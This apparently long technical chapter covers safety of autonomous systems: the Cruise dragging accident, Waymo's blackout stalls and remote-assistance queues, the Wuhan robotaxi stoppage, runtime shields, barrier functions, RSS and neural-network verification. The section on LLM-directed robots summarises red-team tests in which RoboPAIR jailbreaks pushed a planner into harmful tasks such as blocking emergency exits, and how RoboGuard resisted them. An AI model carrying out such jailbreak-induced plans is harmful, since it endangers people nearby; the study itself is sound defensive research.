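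### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and Koopman combined their reports into a single timeline. He advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

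The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crossing on the far side of the junction, and the pedestrian stepped onto it against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
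|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan meet, but the Cruise software does not consider that they may collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering |
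| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins against the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Earlier, while she was crossing in front of it, the car had more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

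The fallback then made her injuries worse. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined the car's response to a crash. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. For a side impact, the response was to pull over.

That choice relied on the object tracking from just before the impact, which was already failing. The car had last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds earlier, and its own body hid much of her from the lidar. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent also identified an error in the car's estimate of its own position. The fallback therefore acted on the same wrong information that had made it necessary. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. In terms of the argument for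 a verified backup, the manoeuvre worked as designed but relied on a wrong state estimate.

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but it detected a wheel spinning, a sign that something was resisting its motion. Wheel slip is a different kind of measurement from a camera image or a lidar echo, and the car could react to it without recognising a person. The degraded mode was supposed to stop the car immediately, but took three seconds. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

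Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no vehicle should move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic had encouraged the company to clear the road quickly. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

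Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still in this accident. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed to drive 300 million miles without such a collision to show by driving alone that the rate had fallen below one in 100 million miles. The evidence that the update worked therefore had to come mainly from simulation and from replaying the accident.

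### Advice from a remote agent

If the car had waited for a person to look at the scene, the pedestrian would have avoided the second injury. Most robotaxi companies employ remote agents for situations that a car's software has trouble interpreting, such as an unusual road closure. In remote assistance, the agent gives advice when the car requests it, but the car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. Tesla's agents can also drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies.

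A remote agent can also be wrong. The report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car was able to reject the agent's advice, but this did not prevent the violation.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles need assistance, so there is no general public figure for how often this fallback is used. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. It gives a median one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car that has stopped to ask a question can easily tolerate these delays, although the Senate report treats them as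 a serious risk. Having no agent free to answer is a much bigger problem for a stopped car.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

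Waymo (2026) described a failure of remote help in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose far above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing also contains rare data on how fallbacks end. California defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point, and they had 1,593 such stops in total. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car manually. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary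 congestion, and that it cannot always tell from its records whether a car needed the help it received.

The 96% is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that blocked a junction for an hour. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing does not include that information. It also gives no figure for a normal day, and Waymo treats its regular quarterly data on stoppages as confidential.

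The consequences for emergency services became public at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to city staff or emergency crews. The authority counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the filing's figure of just under 4% of stops. The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. Waymo apologised, but its representatives declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet.

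Waymo attributes the problem to a backlog of requests, though several experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not adapted them as it grew. It has since added an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. It also told the hearing that it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing problems.

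Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the situation was not unusual: "California loses power all the time."

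Koopman is right that earlier suspension would have helped, but the design of the cars also mattered. They had crossed dark junctions thousands of times, yet some would not move until remote staff responded. Marking a blackout region corrects this, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the car was uncertain. If the marking is wrong, cars that rely on it can all make the same mistake at once.

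### Why the queue grows so fast

Remote help that is ample on one day can be far too little on the next. In an invented example, a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 remote agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every two hours. That makes about 400 requests an hour, and the agents can handle 1,200, so an agent is nearly always free.

During a blackout, each car needs remote help after every ten minutes of driving. The agents can still help only 20 cars a minute, so getting through all 800 takes 40 minutes. In that time, each car drives for ten minutes, spends one minute with an agent and waits for the other 29. At any moment, about 580 of the 800 cars are stopped in the queue.

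In general, with N cars, m agents, a handling time s and a driving time T between requests, the average wait once the agents are fully occupied is about

W = Ns/m − s − T

If the result is zero or negative, the agents can keep up and waits are short. In the example, they can keep up if each car requests help no more than about once every 40 minutes. Waits are negligible over most of that range but rise steeply near the limit, so a company can run for years without any sign of how close it is.

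Hiring more agents is an expensive solution. Doubling the number of agents to 40 still leaves a wait of nine minutes, and keeping up with requests would take about 73. But if the cars ask for help at only one dark junction in six, T rises to 60 minutes and the original 20 agents are enough. This is the reason for marking a blackout region.

How quickly service is suspended also matters. If requests arrive at random, about 230 cars are waiting after five minutes, 370 after ten, and nearly all of the eventual 580 after 55 minutes. Waymo took about that long to suspend service after its requests surged. Suspension also works better early because cars that have not yet reached a dark junction may be able to park, while cars sent back to a depot still have to cross dark junctions.

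This model understates the problem on a real street because it assumes that a car can leave as soon as it has its answer. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. An agent may therefore answer a car that cannot move because the car in front of it is still waiting for an agent. To clear such a jam, agents must handle the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

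Cummings has called for federal rules that would require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Tying the conditions to size makes sense, because a stall that is a nuisance when it affects ten cars can close a district when it affects a thousand. But a minimum number of remote agents would be a poor condition on its own, because the number a fleet needs depends on how often its cars require remote help.

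### Other fleets that stopped together

Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. Dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A stopped car drains its battery if its computers and sensors stay on, so even a safe stop may have a time limit.

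The company acted earlier when a storm approached in November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that Waymo tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service around 11 a.m. on 18 November. At least two cars still got stuck on flooded streets. That is far fewer than in the blackout, but floods and blackouts pose different problems, and storms can be forecast.

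A more serious stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted in the middle of main roads. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and calls to customer service went unanswered. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

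凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's central computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. Baidu had still not published the cause in September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that service had partly resumed in the outer districts. If the lost connection was the cause, each car did what its designers intended, and the danger came from where the cars stopped and how many did so at once. The same fault would also have cut the cars off from remote help, whereas the cars in San Francisco could reach the agents but had to wait for them.

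China suspended new robotaxi licences after the stoppage. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires a vehicle to respond reasonably by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Some companies already design for this. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks in the United States, told Senator Markey that a truck must remain safe when its request for help goes unanswered, for example by pulling off the freeway.

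Such a rule would probably have cleared many of Wuhan's roads, because a lost connection does not impair a car's cameras, brakes or steering. But after a collision, a car may misjudge its surroundings, and the car in San Francisco injured the pedestrian a second time by pulling over. The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong, so the car must first identify the problem correctly.

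## Written rules enforced on a model's output

Engineers can write a rule, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, and have a program check every command against it before the machine acts, whereas a fallback acts after something has gone wrong. If a command would break the rule, the program substitutes one that keeps it. The learned component stays in control the rest of the time, so no separate controller has to take over.

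Like the switching logic for a verified backup, the program has to act while it can still keep the machine safe. It therefore needs a model of how the machine and its surroundings can behave, and it has to block any command that might leave the machine unable to keep the rule.

### Shields for learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more. During training it also tries dangerous actions, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a real machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a program that restricts the network to safe actions. A computer generates the shield from a written rule and a model of the environment.

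They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Two more clauses require the inflow valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The tank model gives only ranges for the flow rates. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.

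The computer then works out which valve settings are safe in each state:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state from which, whatever the valve setting, the water could flow in a way that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, permit only the settings that lead to another unmarked state however the water flows.

For the tank, the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could raise it from 94 to 100. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could drain 3 litres. Both thresholds come from combining the rule with the model, and neither appears in the rule itself.

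Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always permits at least one action, and that it blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both results depend on the model. If the pipe could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank.

The shields were tested in simulation on the tank, a robot moving on a grid, a car driving around a block, and a submarine in an Atari game. Each shield for the tank, the robot and the car took two seconds or less to generate. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface, without changing performance. The results are mostly learning curves, so they do not give a violation rate for the unshielded agents.

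Rules are harder to enforce in large environments because the computer has to analyse every action in every reachable state. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to reduce this work. One is to look only a limited number of steps ahead, as researchers did to enforce 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games. This produced the safest Atari agents available at the time, but it can miss dangers beyond the last step. The other is to analyse only the next few decisions while the machine is running. This method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so it suits machines that can safely wait for an answer, but not a car at speed.

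Some environments are too uncertain for any action to be completely safe. A probabilistic shield blocks an action when the chance of keeping the rule falls below a threshold. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing shields typically assume the designer knows how the environment behaves, which is rarely true. Their shield uses a range for each probability and protects against the worst values in each range. This relaxes the assumption, but the ranges have to come from data, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the sample.

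### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a computer cannot check them one by one. According to Könighofer and colleagues, no algorithm can find the least restrictive way to enforce a rule in every system of this kind. Engineers therefore use a formula that restricts the system somewhat more than necessary.

The usual formula is a control barrier function, written h(x), which assigns a number to each state x. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) defines the safe states as those where h(x) is zero or more. To keep the machine among them, every command must satisfy the barrier condition

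dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

A safety filter changes the network's command u₀ as little as possible to satisfy this condition. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the problem that the filter solves at every control step:

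choose u to minimise ½‖u − u₀‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the combination with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall and has to stay at least one metre away. The network commands the robot's speed u, and d is the distance to the wall. Then h = d − 1, and h falls at the rate u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The table shows what happens if the network keeps commanding 3 m/s.

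| Distance to wall | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 4 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The factor 0.5 determines how late the filter intervenes. With a factor of 2, the robot could travel at 8 m/s five metres from the wall, but to stay within the falling speed limit it would then have to brake at 16 m/s², far beyond what ordinary brakes can do. The formula in this example does not rule out a factor of 2, because it includes no limit on braking.

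Engineers often cannot write down h, for example when the filter has only camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains a network to estimate it. The researchers tested the method on a simulated car whose controller they had deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe driving. Without a filter, the car avoided collisions in only 41% of runs. Their filter altered the controller's commands 45% less than one that waits until the car reaches the boundary and then overrides the command completely. In tests on a real robot arm, it kept the arm safe while leaving the original controller more influence. But the mathematical guarantee applies only where the network's estimate of h is right.

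Filtering can also leave a machine stuck. If a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the filter removes the part of each command that leads into the pillar, which may leave no movement at all. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows simulated robots from a range of starting points stopping at the edge of a round obstacle. After the researchers retrained the controller with the filter in place, every simulated robot reached its goal.

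### A published rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to turn driving rules into formulas. Mobileye's engineers proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS starts from five common-sense rules, including not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. A car hemmed in on all sides cannot prevent others from hitting it, so RSS is designed to ensure only that the car will not cause a crash, provided other road users stay within stated limits.

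Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that each formal rule pairs a condition that the car can check at once with a "proper response" to carry out when the condition is about to fail. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at no more than a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

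Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 55.1 metres before it stops. The front car covers 25 metres while stopping, so the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres, or about two seconds at that speed.

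The proof uses this worst case. If the front car can brake harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems. The researchers also used the proof to generate monitors that report when a simulated car behaves differently from the model.

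#### What the rule assumes and costs

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car in the example hits it at about 23 km/h. A larger B covers more cases but requires a longer gap. With no upper limit on B, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the required gap grows to 65.4 metres. Mobileye's engineers argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

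Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 20 m/s, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,590 an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, about 2,060 with gaps of 1.5 seconds, and about 1,020 with gaps of 65.4 metres. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) calls the original rules unsatisfactory for traffic efficiency and proposes that cars communicate to negotiate the right of way. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted but its distances as intentionally conservative.

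*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Mobileye's then owner, Intel, identifies a case that the formula does not cover. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are braking, even if it would otherwise have stopped behind it. If, in the example, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, but the gap shrinks by almost 1.9 metres before the rear car becomes the slower of the two. Mobileye's proof is still valid because it assumes that the front car can brake harder. An engineer who used the formula without that assumption would get an unsafe distance, and the study provides a corrected version.

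Koopman and colleagues report that RSS was running in Mobileye's test fleet in 2019, but they give no crash figures to show how well it works on real roads.

### Enforcement in training and in use

Engineers can apply a filter during the network's training, in service, or both. A filter used in training protects the machine during exploration, but the network may not learn to obey the rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain why a shield that replaces a network's unsafe actions has to stay in place after training. If the training program gives the network the reward for the replacement action, training does not discourage the unsafe action. The program can instead penalise the network for selecting the unsafe action, but this does not guarantee that the network will stop selecting it.

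*CBF-RL* (2025) tested simulated robots in 1,000 random environments. Robots trained only with a filter did well while it was active and much worse without it. Robots trained with both a filter and a penalty could reach the goal without the filter. This suggests that a penalty helps a network learn the rule, but *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) found that such learning is unreliable. The researchers ran each trained controller for 100 episodes without a filter and counted 724 collisions in total in one type of simulated system. Ordinary reinforcement learning and CBF-RL together accounted for 503 of them.

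Adding a filter only after training is a problem because the network has never learned to work with it. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter and a controller together, reports that a controller without any filter had a safety score of only 21.5% in one task. It also reports that task performance fell and safety became slightly worse when the controller's training no longer accounted for the filter's corrections. The best-supported practice is to train with the filter and keep it in service.

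### Robots directed by language models

Rules for a water tank or a following distance refer only to physical quantities. A robot that takes instructions in plain language also needs rules such as "do not harm anyone", whose meaning depends on the robot's surroundings. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard, which translates such rules into temporal logic while the robot is working.

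The robot's designer writes the rules in advance. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model combines these rules with the robot's map of places and objects to produce formulas. If the map shows a person in region 2, for example, the formula might forbid the robot from going there. This language model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to make it ignore a rule. A conventional program then checks the robot's proposed plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

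To test RoboGuard, the researchers used a second language model as the robot's planner and tried to make it cause harm. They chose seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, wrote ten versions of each, and ran all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment.

When asked directly for the harmful task, the unguarded planner complied 1.3% of the time. RoboPAIR, an automated method for writing prompts that get around a language model's safety training, raised the rate of unsafe plans to 92.3%, and RoboGuard reduced it to 2.3%. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. The robot completed all its harmless tasks with or without RoboGuard.

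On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. By the rule of three, no successes in 35 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of almost 9%. The researchers say RoboGuard did better on hardware because their simulated scenarios were harder.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas. But no person or program checks that the formulas capture what the designer meant, and the observed failures occurred where they did not. In some tests, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. An engineer could review the formulas for a fixed building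 beforehand, but RoboGuard writes new ones whenever the map changes. The RSS formula, by contrast, was published and fixed, so outsiders could examine it and find the case it did not cover.

Other robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. There is no written plan to check, so a safety filter has to correct the movements. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested such a filter on simulated robot arms near moving hazards.

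| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The small drop in completed tasks with the filter was not statistically significant, but the test could not rule out a true drop of three percentage points or more. Without the filter, more than half of the completed tasks involved a collision, which could not be seen from the success rate alone. Even with the filter enforcing a rule against collisions, more than a quarter of episodes still included one.

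### When the rule is incomplete

No one has written rules for every situation. Hasuo notes that each RSS rule covers one driving scenario, that even a simple scenario needs a substantial proof, and that the number of scenarios is huge. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to make progress by splitting a complicated manoeuvre, such as pulling over, into simpler parts and deriving a rule for each.

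Hasuo replies that an incomplete set of rules is still useful. The program enforces the rules where they apply and leaves the network in control elsewhere. A proved rule also stays proved, so the set can only grow. This is a good argument for enforcing the existing rules, but not for calling the whole car safe. If the rules prevent 90% of the network's dangerous errors, the car is ten times safer, and proving the same rules more rigorously would not make it any safer.

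The reply also holds only if obeying a rule does no harm in situations its designers did not consider. Cruise's rule of pulling over after a side impact was sensible in most collisions, but not when a pedestrian was under the car.

### When the state estimate is wrong

Enforced rules depend on a correct state estimate, just as a verified backup does. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that RSS's guarantee fails if the car does not detect the vehicle ahead. RoboGuard has the same weakness, since it writes no rule to protect a person who is missing from the map. Robotaxis that misread the scene or acted on bad advice have passed stopped school buses despite an explicit law against it.

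In the tests on robot arms, smaller errors in the assumed shape of the hazard also mattered a great deal. A rival filter called OSCBF had more collisions than the new one in all six conditions. But when the researchers enclosed the hazard in a sphere, a cruder shape than the fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in one of those conditions was 25.8%, no longer significantly different from the new filter's.

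Designers can again add a margin for the worst case, but for RSS that margin can be larger than people would accept. Koopman and colleagues calculated that, at 25 m/s, RSS requires a following distance of 40.5 metres if both cars have good grip, but 695 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car is not.

They propose dividing the operating conditions into small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice", and proving a separate distance for each. The car must then use its own measurements, weather reports and maps to work out which region it is in. A car that wrongly chose the 40.5-metre distance on ice could hit a braking vehicle at more than 80 km/h. The proposal does not remove the uncertainty, as they acknowledge, but it confines it to the question of whether the car has chosen the right region. Engineers can test that question separately and answer it cautiously when in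 doubt.

### When no permitted action remains

Two rules that are reasonable separately can together leave the machine no permitted action. In the warehouse example, a robot that approaches the wall too fast cannot stay a metre away from it without exceeding its braking limits. The quadratic program then has no solution. Programmers often let the filter relax the safety condition in such cases so that it still produces a command, but the guarantee no longer holds.

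*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared several filters on simulated cars at a roundabout and an intersection. The main cause of failure was that sometimes no command satisfied all the constraints. Filters that checked the barrier condition only for the next step had to relax it in 18% to 59% of steps, and every collision with these filters followed a step in which no command satisfied all the constraints.

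Filters that also kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented every collision, including on a map not used to train the controllers. Traffic flow rose from 0.87 cars a second without a filter to about 1.2, because cars that would have crashed reached their exits.

Designers can rule out some conflicts before the machine is built. The method for generating shields does this automatically, since it permits only actions that leave another safe action available at the next step. For barrier functions, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify in advance that a permitted command will always exist. The tests apply to systems with linear equations of motion, so they don't cover a car that is skidding or turning sharply.

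RSS's following-distance rules don't conflict with one another because each nearby car sets only an upper limit on acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies all of them. Mobileye's engineers warn that a plausible extra rule, requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, could require the car to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Ranking the rules settles some of the remaining conflicts. RoboGuard puts its safety rules above the user's wishes, so it can always reject a harmful plan. The ranking does not help when two safety rules contradict each other, such as when the only way out of a hazardous area is through a room that the privacy rule forbids the robot to enter. For those cases, the designer has to decide in advance which rule the robot should break.

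## Mathematical proofs about the network itself

A program that enforces a rule in operation would have nothing to correct if engineers could prove beforehand that the network never breaks the rule. Neural-network verification aims at such proofs. Engineers state a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to show that the network N satisfies

x ∈ X ⟹ N(x) ∈ Y

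for every x. Unlike exhaustive testing, this works even when X has infinitely many members, such as all distances between 1,000 and 2,000 feet. The verifier either proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or gives up without an answer. A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining.

### Exact search and bound propagation

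Most verifiers were developed for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum z if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If we know which units have positive sums, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of positive and non-positive sums. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

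Exact search covers all the combinations but tries to rule out most of them in large groups. Reluplex first finds values that satisfy the linear equations, ignoring the ReLU rule, and then repairs the units that break the rule. It splits the problem into a positive and a negative case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. On the networks Katz and colleagues tested, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

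Bound propagation instead calculates a range for each unit from the ranges in the layer before. An example network in *Reluplex* has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Calculated range of y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
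| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The bounds prove the statement for the narrow input range. The statement is also true for the wide range, but the bounds are too loose to prove it because they allow both hidden units to be 1 at once. This cannot happen, since h₁ is 1 only when x = 1 and h₂ is 1 only when x = −1.

Splitting the wide range at zero solves the problem. On each half, one of the units is always zero, so the calculated range of y shrinks to 0 to 1. Another solution is to keep track of how each unit depends on x. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so

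y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best current tools combine linear bounds of this kind with splitting and run both on graphics processors.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude determine which network runs.

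Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. Two require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested. In total, Reluplex checked 171 combinations of property and network. It proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The searches that finished took about ten days of computing in total.

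One counterexample confirmed that a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, a fault that had also appeared in simulation. The other 35 all violated one property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later decided that these violations were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the written property and not in the networks. A single counterexample also doesn't show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calculated that at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs to one network violate this property.

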